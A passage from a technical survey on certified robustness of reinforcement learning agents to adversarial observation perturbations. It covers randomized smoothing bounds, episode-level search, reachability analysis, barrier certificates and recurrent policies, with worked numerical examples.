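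A fixed number of episodes limits the size of the perturbation that can be certified. With 10,000 episodes, ε can't exceed about 3.4σ/√H. For 500 steps of Pong at σ = 0.03, the limit is 0.0046, and changing a single colour value on the screen by one brightness level uses 0.0039 of that.

The certifier could keep the ratio ε√H/σ fixed by raising the noise level σ in proportion to √H, but the noise would eventually hide the information the agent needs to choose its actions. Giving the adversary a fixed budget for the whole episode removes the episode length H from the formula, but the average allowance per step then shrinks as the episode gets longer.

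CROP's bound on the mean reward subtracts Lε√H from the noisy agent's mean reward without an attack, where L is now based on the range of possible total rewards. In the 100-step example, this subtracts 80% of the range. For an agent that wins 95% of its games, the bound on the winning probability would be 0.15, compared with 0.74 from policy smoothing. Wu and colleagues call this bound too loose for practical use.

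### What 10,000 episodes can certify

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on CartPole, Pong, Freeway and Mountain Car. They ran 10,000 noisy episodes per setting and certified the mean reward with 95% confidence. The adversary could perturb each frame only once, when it first appeared, although the agents for Pong and CartPole looked at the last four or five frames. The totals in the table are the time per episode on one graphics processor, multiplied by 10,000.

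| Task | Steps per episode | Seconds per episode | Time for 10,000 episodes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Up to 200 | 0.13–0.20 | 22–33 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Pong, one round | About 100 | 0.38–0.46 | 63–77 minutes | 11 hours |
| Mountain Car | Up to 999 | 0.67–0.91 | 1.9–2.5 hours | 38 minutes |
| Freeway | 250 | About 1.4 | 3.8 hours | 14 hours |
| Pong, full game | Not fixed | 3.8–4.7 | 11–13 hours | 12 hours |

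These times are modest for networks that take images as input, and the same 10,000 episodes give the guarantee for every budget B. In CartPole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward against any attack was higher than an undefended agent's measured reward under an actual attack.

In the full game of Pong, however, which lasts until one player has scored 21 goals, the certificates guaranteed less than even the undefended agent achieved under attack. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the worst-case game behind the formula, in which one early perturbation can ruin all later rewards. Each round of Pong starts almost afresh, so a perturbation can do little harm beyond the current round.

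If an adversary needs a perturbation of size b to win one round, it needs one of size 5b to win 25 rounds, because the total size is the square root of the sum of the squared sizes. A useful certificate for the full game should therefore cover a budget several times larger than a single-round certificate does. But the agent tolerates no more noise in the full game than in a single round, so the ratio of budget to noise, B/σ, rises. With p = 0.95, raising B/σ from 1 to 5 lowers the guarantee from 0.74 to 0.0004.

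Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, which lost much less reward than the certificates allow. The certificates may be loose for these games, or the attack may have been weak. An attacker can raise the average Q-value of a bad action, but the agent acts on a single noisy observation and may still choose a good action.

### Using the whole distribution of rewards

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the mean reward directly instead of going through thresholds. Let z be the factor by which an attack changes an episode's probability, and J the episode's reward. The mean reward under attack is then the average of z · J over episodes played without an attack. The factor z is unknown, but the adversary's budget limits how far it can be from 1. *ReCePS* expresses this limit as a bound on an f-divergence, the average of f(z) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0,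 and finds the z within the limit that gives the lowest mean reward.

That search looks enormous, since z can differ for every possible episode. But the problem is convex, and its dual has only two unknown numbers, ν and η:

maximize ν · (η − E[f*(η + δ − J/ν)]) over ν > 0 and all η,

where δ is the limit on the divergence and f* is the convex conjugate of f, a standard transformation of it. Mu and colleagues find good values of ν and η from 1,000 episodes. They then compute the bound itself from 10,000 new ones, with 99% confidence.

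The reported bounds are tighter than those from policy smoothing, most clearly in Freeway, although the advantage shrinks as σ grows. The method took 0.016 seconds per budget in CartPole, against 0.039 for policy smoothing, and both took 0.03 seconds in Freeway. These times can't include playing the episodes, so the time saved is negligible next to the half hour or so of simulation.

The tighter bounds in *ReCePS* are surprising. The worst-case one-step game can be adjusted to reproduce any reward distribution by making the reward fall gradually as the first noisy coordinate rises. The threshold method gives the exact mean reward under attack in that game, so with unlimited episodes, no valid method that uses only the sampled rewards could give a higher bound. If the *ReCePS* bounds are valid, the improvement must come from how the two methods handle a limited number of samples.

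The choice of confidence bound can greatly change the certificate obtained from the same samples. Suppose all 10,000 episodes succeed. An inequality that bounds the whole reward distribution at once, which Kumar and colleagues use for full Pong, certifies only p ≥ 0.986 at 95% confidence, while a test for this one probability certifies p ≥ 0.9997. At B/σ = 3, the resulting guarantees are 0.21 and 0.67. In CartPole, Kumar and colleagues found that bounding each threshold separately gave slightly better certificates than bounding the whole distribution.

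ReCePS also covers perturbations with a limited l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and attacks that replace a limited number of the agent's actions. For the l1 norm, it uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The printed formula for this distance, 2Φ(ε/(2σ²) − 1), is evidently a misprint for 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1, because it gives 0.32 instead of 0 when there is no perturbation.

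Policy smoothing already handles the l1 case, because the l2 norm of a perturbation is never larger than its l1 norm, so any perturbation within an l1 budget of σ is also within an l2 budget of σ. It also gives a stronger guarantee than the total variation distance. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the formula of Kumar and colleagues gives a guarantee of 0.74 at this budget, while the total variation distance gives 0.57.

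### Certificates that penalize bad episodes

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extends ReCePS to the exponential utility

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βJ)],

where J is again the episode's total reward and β is negative. For β near 0, this is approximately the mean reward plus β/2 times the variance, so it penalizes unpredictable results. A more negative β penalizes them more.

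For example, one agent earns 200 in 95% of its episodes and 0 in the rest, while another always earns 180. The first has the higher mean, 190, but with β = −0.01 its utility is only 172, while the second agent's is still 180. With β = −0.05, the first agent's utility falls to 60.

An attack widens the gap between mean reward and exponential utility. At B/σ = 1, the formula for policy smoothing guarantees that the first agent earns 200 in at least 74% of its episodes. Its mean reward is therefore at least 148, but its exponential utility at β = −0.01 is only guaranteed to be at least 102. Policy smoothing can certify exponential utility without a new theorem because it bounds the probability of exceeding every reward threshold.

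The experiments in the 2026 paper, on standard control environments and a machine-replacement problem, concern training more than certification. Agents trained with some risk aversion usually had higher certified bounds than agents trained to maximize the mean, especially when the adversary had a large budget. This was true even when the certificate was for the mean. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again by making the agents overly cautious. A designer therefore has to tune β by experiment, and each new value requires training another agent and running another set of episodes.

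### Observations with thousands of pixels

These formulas don't depend on the number of inputs, so smoothing should work equally well for CartPole and Pong, but only if perturbations are measured in the l2 norm. If the adversary may change each of d inputs by up to ε, its l2 budget is ε√d for one observation and ε√(dH) for an episode.

A CartPole episode of 200 steps contains 800 numbers, so the budget is about 28ε. In the version of Pong that Kumar and colleagues used, each frame has 84 by 84 grey pixels. One round contains about 705,600 numbers, so the budget is 840ε. If ε is one brightness level, 1/255, the budget is 3.3. To keep B/σ at 1, the noise would need a standard deviation of 3.3 per pixel, more than three times the difference between black and white.

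A different kind of noise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the noise on d pixels has an average variance of s² per pixel, with any distribution and any dependence between pixels. If we multiply each pixel's noise by a sign, +1 or −1, and add the results, the variance of the sum averages ds² over all possible sign patterns. At least one pattern therefore gives a standard deviation of at most s√d. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign in that pattern moves the sum by dε.

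A policy could choose its action by checking whether this sum exceeds a threshold. If s is much smaller than ε√d, the shift is far larger than the noise, and the attacker can almost always change the action. A certificate valid for every policy must hold for this one too, so the noise per pixel has to grow in proportion to √d.

The argument does not rule out certificates that use some knowledge of the policy. Few useful policies depend on a sum over every pixel with arbitrary signs. If a policy first reduces the image to a few reliable numbers, such as the positions of the ball and the paddles in Pong, the noise could be added to those numbers instead of the pixels, so that d is small. However, the certifier would then have to prove how far the adversary can move those numbers, which is itself a verification problem.

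### What the noise costs the agent

Noise also lowers the agent's performance when nobody is attacking. A CartPole episode ends when the pole tilts past 0.21 radians. If the observations are in radians and σ is 0.2, the noise in a single reading is typically about that large, so the agent has to infer the pole's real angle from the other measurements and earlier frames. Kumar and colleagues add noise during training so that agents learn to cope with it. Training on Freeway was so unstable that they trained five agents at each noise level and kept the best.

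More noise improves the guarantee only while the agent can still do its task. If B is 0.2 and an agent with σ = 0.1 succeeds in 99% of its episodes without an attack, its guarantee is 0.63. Doubling σ halves B/σ, and the guarantee rises to 0.74 if the agent still succeeds 95% of the time without an attack, but drops below 0.63 if that success rate falls below about 91%. In experiments by Mu and colleagues, increasing σ likewise made policies more robust up to a point and then reduced the reward.

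A policy that ignores its observations is perfectly robust to changes in them, and adding noise to them does not lower its reward. Atari games are deterministic by default, so an agent could win by memorizing a sequence of moves. Kumar and colleagues prevented this by using versions that sometimes repeat the agent's previous action at random. A certified radius should therefore carry little weight if an agent can play the game without relying much on its observations.

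The guarantee covers only the policy with the noise. If an operator switches the noise off to get a better score, the original network may be as fragile as before. CROP's per-step certificates apply to a policy that averages Q-values over many noisy copies, whereas policy smoothing certifies an agent that acts on one noisy copy, so a certificate for one does not apply to the other. If the network would choose "left" on 60% of the noisy copies in some state and "right" on the rest, the agent that acts on one copy will go right 40% of the time, while the averaging agent will nearly always make the same choice.

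The noise must also be unpredictable. In the proof, the adversary chooses each perturbation before the agent draws the noise for that step. An attacker who could predict the agent's random number generator could choose each perturbation to suit the noise, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

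## Guarantees over a whole episode

A certificate for a single decision no longer helps once the adversary can change that decision. A different action leads to a different state, where the agent receives an uncertified observation and the adversary can interfere again. A guarantee for the whole episode must account for everything that can follow from the changed action.

### The adversary's own decision process

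An adversary who attacks a fixed policy also has to plan ahead, because steering the agent into a bad position may lower the agent's reward only many steps later. Zhang and colleagues prove that this planning problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. The adversary sees the true state s. Its action is the observation ŝ it shows the agent, chosen from a perturbation set B(s), and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

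The policy's value under the strongest attack, V(s), therefore satisfies a Bellman equation much like the one for Q-values:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · E[R + γV(s′)],

where π(a | ŝ) is the probability that the policy takes action a when it observes ŝ, and E averages over the next states s′ that can follow from the true state s and the action a.

Standard theory then shows that, if the environment has finitely many states, a strongest adversary exists and needs neither randomness nor memory of earlier steps. Repeatedly replacing V with the right-hand side of the equation converges to the correct values, and each pass over the states multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, 688 passes are enough to reduce the error to a thousandth of its initial value. For an episode of H steps, H passes working backwards from the last step give the exact answer.

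These passes are quick in a small environment, but not for a CartPole table with 100 million cells. If the sensor error can shift each of the four readings by up to five cells in either direction, every state has 11⁴ = 14,641 possible observations, and one pass requires about 1.5 trillion evaluations. A valid proof would also have to cover the differences between states in the same cell.

For a deterministic policy, the minimum over observations reduces to a minimum over the actions that some observation in B(s) can trigger. Finding those actions is the single-decision problem from the earlier sections. A verifier with loose bounds will include some actions that the adversary can't cause, which makes V too low but still a valid lower bound.

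One can also train a second agent as the adversary. The trained adversary may be weaker than the strongest one, so the original agent's reward against it is an upper bound on V, as with any other attack.

Zhang and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't require solving the equation. An adversary can lower the value of any state by at most

2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · Rmax · D.

Rmax is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any permitted observation of it. With γ = 0.99, the coefficient of Rmax · D is 19,802. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.005. For a deterministic policy, D is 1 if the adversary can change its action in even one state. The bound is more useful in training, where it justifies a penalty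 on changes in the action probabilities.

### Why there may be no best robust policy

Finding the policy with the highest value under attack is harder than evaluating a given policy, and sometimes there isn't one. Zhang and colleagues show this with an environment that has three states and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" takes it from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, or from S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of S1 and for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary can make any state look like any other. (The paper's printed list of transitions contains slips, but its values fit this version.)

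The table gives each policy's value under the strongest attack, with γ = 0.99. The values for the last two policies follow from the same equations.

| Policy | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 43 | 85 | 71 |

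The first policy is optimal without an adversary and earns 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary shows it S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when the true state is S2 or S3. The other policies ignore their observations, so the adversary can't affect them.

To earn 100 from S2, a policy has to stay whatever it observes, since otherwise the adversary would show it an observation that makes it move. But always staying earns nothing from S1, where another policy in the table earns 61, so no policy is best in all three states. In this example, a random policy can also be better than every deterministic one, which never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process. Tossing a coin earns at least 50 from every state, and none of the eight deterministic policies does.

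The theorem covers only policies that act on the current observation alone, and it requires the best policy to be best from every state. If the designer cares only about one starting state, a finite environment does have a best policy of this kind, because the value under attack is the minimum of finitely many continuous functions of the policy's probabilities. Neither case affects certification, which starts from a given policy.

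### CROP's tree of possible episodes

CROP-LoRE, the method behind CROP's worst-case reward bound, applies the adversary's decision process to agents that average Q-values over noisy copies of each observation. It lists the actions the adversary can cause in each state and follows all of them.

The radius that certifies the best action extends to larger sets of actions. Let q₁ be the smoothed value of the best action and qₖ₊₁ that of the action ranked k + 1, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the agent takes one of its k best actions whenever the perturbation is smaller than

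rₖ = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(qₖ₊₁)).

In the earlier example, the two best actions had smoothed values of 7 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and σ was 0.1. If a third action has a smoothed value of 2, then r₁ is 0.026 and r₂ is 0.068. With ε = 0.02 only the best action is possible, with ε = 0.05 the best two are, and with ε = 0.1 the search has to cover all three.

The search works as follows:

1. Set ε to 0 and play the episode once. Its reward is the first lower bound.
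2. In every state visited, compute the radii and put each action that is still impossible into a queue, sorted by the radius at which it becomes possible.
3. Take the smallest radius from the queue as the new ε. Return the environment to the state in question, take the new action and play on, branching wherever ε allows several actions.
4. Record the lowest total reward among all complete paths as the guarantee for this ε, then go back to step 2 for the new states.

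The result is a staircase that gives a guaranteed reward for every ε up to the point where the search stops.

With |A| actions and H steps there can be |A|ᴴ paths, which for 200 steps of Pong is about 4 × 10¹⁵⁵. Wu and colleagues reduce this number in two ways. If no reward is negative, the search can abandon a path once its reward so far reaches the lowest total already found. The search also stores its results so that it doesn't explore the same state twice. They therefore give the running time in terms of the number of distinct states explored. But that number can grow exponentially with the dimension of the state, and they recommend against using the method for large action sets or long horizons.

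Smoothing one state with 10,000 samples took 2 to 9 seconds, and whole searches took from a few hours to five days. If smoothing accounts for most of that time, five days is enough to smooth roughly 50,000 to 200,000 states. A tree with two possible actions at every step reaches 131,071 states after 16 steps, so the method depends on most decisions being certified.

The environment must also be deterministic, so that the search can find the next state by trying an action once. In a random environment, it would have to follow every possible outcome or average over them. The search also needs a simulator that can return to earlier states. The guarantee covers only the starting state at the root of the tree. CartPole's physics are deterministic, for example, but its starting state is random, so a certificate for one start does not cover the others.

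### What the search certified in Freeway and Pong

Wu and colleagues ran CROP-LoRE over 200 steps of each game. In Freeway, agents trained with RadialRL, which minimizes a bound on the worst-case training loss, had the best guarantees. With σ = 0.75, one of these agents was guaranteed 2 points against an adversary that could perturb every observation by an l2 norm of up to 1.2. That is about enough to shift every value in the full colour image by one brightness level.

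More noise sometimes lowered the guarantee. Raising σ to 1 reduced the same agent's guarantee to 1 point. At ε = 0.001, an agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method was guaranteed 3 points with σ = 0.005 but 1 point with much more noise.

In Pong, the guarantees were above zero only for small σ and a narrow range of small ε. Zero means very little here. To make pruning possible, Wu and colleagues counted a lost ball as 0 instead of −1, so 0 is the lowest possible score. (They describe this change as one to Freeway, but only Pong has a ball.)

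Over a wide range of ε, an attack reduced the agent's reward to the certified bound, so the bound was exact there. CROP's bound on the mean is much looser.

For CartPole, the horizon was only 10 steps. The search can prune a path once its total reward reaches the lowest total found so far. Because the agent earns a point at every step, this happens only near the end of a path, so pruning saves little computation. Pushing the cart the same way at every step topples the pole after about nine steps, so a 10-step guarantee covers little more than the shortest possible episode.

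The overall confidence also falls as more states are certified. Each radius comes from random samples and has probability α of being wrong, so Wu and colleagues give the overall confidence as (1 − α)ᴺ, where N is the largest number of explored states in which the adversary can perturb the observation. They expect N to be small because attackers can usually perturb only a few steps. But if the adversary can perturb every observation, as the reward bound assumes, every explored state counts toward N. With their α of 0.05, the confidence drops below 50% at 14 states. Lowering α to 5 × 10⁻⁷ would keep it at 95% for 100,000 states, and only about five times as many samples would be needed to keep the sampling error the same.

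### Following a set of states

A tree of episodes can't start from infinitely many states, and a bound on reward doesn't prove safety. Reachability analysis deals with both problems by following whole sets of states. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, use the term "neural feedback loop" for a system controlled by a neural network. If f is one step of the closed loop and X₀ the set of starting states, the reachable sets are

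R₀ = X₀ and Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ).

The loop is safe for H steps if none of the sets R₀ to Rₕ contains an unsafe state.

There are two ways to check this. Unrolling joins H copies of the policy and the environment into one large network and verifies that network. It loses no precision, but over 200 steps a policy with two layers of 64 neurons becomes a network of 25,600 neurons. Even if each copy has only five unstable neurons, the full network has 1,000. The other way is to enclose R₁ in a simple shape such as a box, use the box as the starting set for the next step, and repeat. Computation then grows only linearly with H, but each step adds to the error from earlier steps.

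Two steps of a very small system are enough to show the problem. The state x is a deviation from some target, and without control it doubles at every step. The policy observes x and applies the correction

u = 2.5 · ReLU(−x) − 2.5 · ReLU(x),

so the next state is 2x + u. The two ReLUs together compute −2.5x, which means that the true deviation halves and changes sign at every step. The system starts anywhere between −1 and 1, and any deviation larger than 1.5 is unsafe.

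| Method | Largest deviation after step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Linear bounds on u in terms of x | 1.25 | 1.5625 |
| Separate range for u | 4.5 | 20.25 |

The crudest method computes the range of u, −2.5 to 2.5, and adds it to the range of 2x, −2 to 2. The resulting bound on the deviation, 4.5, is too loose even though the range of u is exact. A deviation of 4.5 would require x = 1 and u = 2.5 at the same time, but the policy applies 2.5 only at x = −1. Everett and colleagues criticize some earlier methods for allowing both extremes of control in every state.

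Their own method bounds u from above and below by linear functions of the observation and substitutes these into the dynamics. The best upper bound is u ≤ 1.25 − 2x, so 2x + u is at most 1.25, which proves the first step safe. But the second step must then start from a deviation of up to 1.25 instead of the true 0.5, and the bound rises to 1.5625. The proof fails there, even though the real system gets safer with each step.

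Splitting the starting set at 0 solves the problem. In each half, the sign of x is known at every step, so both ReLUs are linear and all bounds are exact. Unrolling would also work. The unrolled network has 2H ReLUs and in principle 4ᴴ on/off combinations, but the sign of x at the first step determines all the later signs, so a good verifier needs only one split. Larger systems are rarely this easy to verify, because the range of possible states usually makes more neurons unstable in the later copies.

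Everett and colleagues report that linear bounds combined with splitting produced sets with one-fifth the excess size of those from Reach-SDP, an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, and required 150 times less computation. For linear dynamics, the bounds have a closed-form solution that is about ten times faster to compute than solving for them with a linear programming solver. The method covers sensor errors, bounded random disturbances and polynomial dynamics. Everett and colleagues applied it to a simulated quadrotor and a system with 270 state variables.

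The number of pieces limits splitting. With ten parts per coordinate, a grid for the 270-variable system would have 10²⁷⁰ boxes. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes a method that keeps splitting only the pieces that might enlarge the final set. The verifier first runs the network on random samples, then stops refining any piece whose computed outputs already lie within the range the samples reached.

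A designer may also know where the system must end up and want to know where it can safely start. For many classical systems, this only requires running the equations in reverse, but a neural network generally has no inverse because many inputs can give the same output. Everett and colleagues instead use relaxations of the network to compute a set of states that are guaranteed to lead to the target.

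These methods need a model of the dynamics and of how states produce observations. This requirement is reasonable for a quadrotor with position sensors, but Everett lists cameras and other realistic perception systems among the open problems.

### Policies with a few discrete actions

Reachability is especially difficult for Q-networks because the action changes abruptly where two Q-values are equal. In CartPole, one push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2 to the left or right. If a set of states crosses a decision boundary even slightly, the policy pushes left in some of those states and right in the others, and a box around both outcomes is about 0.4 wider in velocity than the original set. For comparison, the starting velocities span only 0.1. The wider box will probably cross more decision boundaries at the next step.

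The verifier could keep the two outcomes in separate sets, but then the number of sets can double at every step, as in CROP's tree.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid part of the problem by converting the network into an equivalent decision tree. Each inner node tests which side of a hyperplane the observation lies on. The first tests determine which ReLUs are on, and the rest compare the network's outputs, so that only one action is possible at each leaf. The conversion skips branches that no observation can reach, and Chang and colleagues prove that the tree's size grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer.

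The tree makes exactly the same decisions as the network, so an operator can verify the tree and run the network. Verifying the closed loop with the tree was up to 21 times faster for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for CartPole. The difference may be due to the number of inputs, two for MountainCar and four for CartPole, since more inputs let the same neurons create many more regions.

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verifying continuous and hybrid systems, provides a public test of reachability tools. Its category for neural network controllers includes tasks such as adaptive cruise control and balancing a pendulum. Unlike VNN-COMP problems, which involve a single query to a fixed network, these tasks require the tool to follow the dynamics over time, typically for tens of control steps.

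### How hardness grows with the number of steps

Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty of long horizons altogether. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues study a ReLU network whose output becomes its next input. The network has four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons per layer. They ask whether some starting point in a given box leads to a target region, such as a set of unsafe states, within T steps. The complexity of this problem depends on how T is written in the input.

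| How the problem states the number of steps | Can the loop reach the unsafe region? |
|---|---|
| In unary (T written as T marks) | NP-complete |
| In binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

If the number of steps T is written in unary, a million steps take a million symbols, so an algorithm whose running time is proportional to T still counts as polynomial. In binary, a million takes only 20 digits, and each further digit doubles the number of steps. If the number of steps has no limit, a search will eventually find any violation that exists, but no algorithm can recognize every safe loop.

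To prove this, Bournez and colleagues show that the loop can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. As in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, the base-4 digits 1 and 3 store the data, here the tape symbols 0 and 1 respectively. The tape "1, 0" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Multiplying by 4 gives 3.25, so the first digit is 3, and the remainder of 0.25 encodes the rest of the tape. A ReLU network can do this arithmetic exactly.

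Four numbers are enough for the whole machine. The first stores the tape to the left of the head, the second stores the tape to the right along with the machine's internal state, and the third is working space. The fourth is used to rule out starting points that don't encode a tape. Before reading a digit, the network computes an error term that is zero if the digit is 1 or 3 and positive if the stored number lies strictly between the permitted ranges. For the number 0.6, whose first digit is 2, the error is 0.4. The fourth number records the largest error so far. It must be zero in the target region, so only a genuine computation can reach that region.

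A question about what a Turing machine does within T steps thus becomes a question about a loop that runs for a number of steps proportional to T. The network stays the same size however long the computation runs. At each of the three levels, estimating the loop's lowest possible output to within any fixed error below 1/4 is as hard as the exact question.

### What the ladder means for a real environment

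In this theorem, a single network represents both the policy and the environment, which is accurate if the environment is piecewise linear. But Bournez and colleagues choose the whole network freely, including the part that represents the environment, and they do not show that any particular environment, such as CartPole, can be used in such a computation.

The construction also needs unlimited precision. Every shift of the tape multiplies a number, and any error in it, by 4. A standard double-precision number holds about 26 base-4 digits, so nothing of the original tape would be left after 26 shifts. On a computer with finite memory, the loop has finitely many states, so the problem is decidable in principle, though four 64-bit numbers have 2²⁵⁶ combinations. In a physical system, a little random disturbance at each step would erase the later digits even sooner.

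The construction requires magnifying deviations, but stabilizing controllers usually shrink them. Bournez and colleagues believe that the NEXP-complete and undecidable levels disappear for networks that never increase the distance between two points, but haven't proved it.

An episode of 500 steps belongs in the first row of the table. Proving safety over such an episode is coNP-complete, like certifying a single decision, so it is no harder in principle, but the network is up to 500 times larger.

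### Conditions on a single step

Some proofs avoid long horizons by showing that the system can never leave a safe set. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(s) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 after one more step.

By induction, B stays at or below 0 forever, so the system never becomes unsafe.

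For the system that doubles its deviation, B(x) = |x| − 1 is a valid certificate even with sensor errors. If the policy observes x + d instead of x, with |d| at most 0.1, the next state is −0.5x − 2.5d, and its size is at most 0.5|x| + 0.25. From any deviation up to 1, the next deviation is at most 0.75, so the deviation stays within 1 for episodes of any length, even if an adversary perturbs every observation. The certificate holds for sensor errors of up to 0.2, at which the next deviation can be exactly 1.

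A Lyapunov function proves that the system approaches a target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step. Without sensor errors, V(x) = |x| halves at every step, so a deviation of 1 falls below 0.01 after seven steps. With errors of up to 0.1, V is guaranteed to decrease only while |x| is above 0.5, so the system settles into the band from −0.5 to 0.5.

A property can be true but fail the one-step test. Suppose commands take effect one step late. The state consists of the current position x and a pending command y, the next position is y, and the policy's next command is the average of x and y. Both x and y start at 1 or below, and positions above 1 are unsafe. The one-step test fails because a safe position of 0 with a pending command of 5 leads to position 5. The system can never reach that state, but the test doesn't account for this.

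k-induction strengthens the assumption. It requires a proof that the first k states are safe and that any k safe states in a row are followed by another safe state. With k = 2, two safe positions in a row mean that x and y are both at most 1. The next command is their average, which is at most 1 as well, so the position after those two is also safe. The verifier needs k copies of the policy instead of H. For a policy with 128 neurons and an episode of 500 steps, that is 256 neurons rather than 64,000.

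### What finding and checking a certificate costs

Checking a barrier certificate is an ordinary verification problem, but it covers the whole region where B ≤ 0 instead of a small box around one observation, so many more neurons are unstable. In the example, linear bounds without splitting bound the next deviation at 1.25 even with perfect sensors, which doesn't prove that it stays below 1. One split is enough there, but a system with more state variables may need a great many.

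Two of the VNN-COMP benchmarks described earlier, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, are of this kind. The best tool settled every instance in both, but no system in them had more than six state variables.

The computation needed to find a certificate is harder to predict. Efficient methods exist for linear systems, but for a neural policy the usual approach is trial and error. A program generates a candidate function B, often a second neural network trained on sampled states. A verifier then searches for a state that violates one of the three conditions. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and tries again. This loop may never end, and stopping it before it finds a certificate proves nothing about the policy.

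Every safe loop has a barrier certificate in theory, because B can be −1 on the states that the loop can reach and 1 everywhere else. That function may be too complicated to write down. The undecidability result of Bournez and colleagues implies that some safe loops have no certificate that an algorithm can check. If they all had one, a program could try every possible certificate while searching for violations in parallel. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the problem would be decidable.

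### When the environment is random

If disturbances have no upper limit, nothing can rule out an unsafe state completely, and the certificate has to bound its probability. The conditions on B change accordingly. B must never be negative, it must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its average after one step may exceed its current value by at most some small number c. The probability of becoming unsafe within H steps is then at most

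B(s₀) + cH.

This replaces simulating many episodes with checking a condition on one step, but the verifier now has to bound both the network's outputs and an average over the disturbances.

The choice of B can make an enormous difference. Suppose the deviation x again halves and changes sign at every step, but Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is added to it, and the system starts within 0.05 of the target. A deviation of 1.5 is still the limit. The simple choice B(x) = x²/2.25 has a c of about 0.0011, and for 500 steps the bound is 0.56. Anyone who stopped there might conclude that the system is dangerous. With

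B(x) = exp(100 · (x² − 2.25)),

the average rises by less than 10⁻⁹⁸ per step, and the bound for the same 500 steps is below 10⁻⁹⁵.

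## Policies with memory

All the guarantees so far concern policies that choose each action from the current observation. Many tasks are only partly observed, meaning the observation leaves out something the agent needs to know. A single frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Agents for Pong usually take the last few frames as input, which only adds inputs to an ordinary feedforward network. Recent frames don't help a robot that has to act on something it saw 300 steps ago.

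A recurrent neural network (RNN) has a memory, a list of numbers known as the hidden state h, which it updates at every step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the observation. The policy computes its action from hₜ. In the simplest RNN, f is a single layer,

hₜ = σ(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b),

where σ is an activation such as ReLU or tanh (an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1). The weights Wₓ and Wₕ and the bias b are the same at every step.

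A certificate for one decision has to cover two uncertain inputs, the current observation and the policy's memory. The perturbation set limits the observation, but the possible memories depend on everything earlier in the episode, including earlier perturbations.

### Memories that no history can produce

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor one metre long and has to return to where it started. Its sensor reads its position x, between 0 and 1, but the current reading doesn't reveal the starting point. The robot therefore remembers two numbers, its latest reading m and its distance d from the start:

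mₜ = xₜ and dₜ = dₜ₋₁ + xₜ − mₜ₋₁,

with m₀ = x₀ and d₀ = 0. The intermediate readings cancel, so dₜ is always xₜ − x₀. It stays between −1 and 1 however long the episode lasts.

A verifier that keeps a separate range for each number misses this. After one step, its ranges are 0 to 1 for m and −1 to 1 for d. These ranges allow m = 0 and d = 1, which would mean that the robot moved up a metre to reach 0 and so started outside the corridor. No real history produces this memory, but the verifier can't exclude it, and if the next reading is 1, d becomes 2. The bound on d grows by 1 at every step, reaching 500 after 500 steps. If the policy does something harmful whenever d exceeds 1.5, certification fails at the second step.

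The update in this example has no activation function, so the box alone causes the error. Linear bound propagation through all the steps at once would be exact, because the readings would still cancel. In a real RNN, however, every unstable neuron adds a relaxation error, and the recurrence carries that error into all later steps.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, measured how hard it is to undo this. They tested classifiers rather than policies, using small photographs cut into sequences. For each of 50 inputs, they raised the perturbation radius until the linear bounds could no longer certify the input, then split a few influential neurons and recomputed the bounds. They split neurons at early steps first, because tighter bounds there tighten all later bounds. In a network with 64 ReLU units, splitting recovered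 32 of the 50 certificates for sequences of 8 steps but only 12 for sequences of 32 steps. With tanh units, the number fell from 30 to 4. Some of the remaining inputs may not have been robust at that radius, but Lin and Hong attribute the decline to their fixed budget of splits, which removes a smaller share of the error in a longer sequence.

### Four ways to bound the memory

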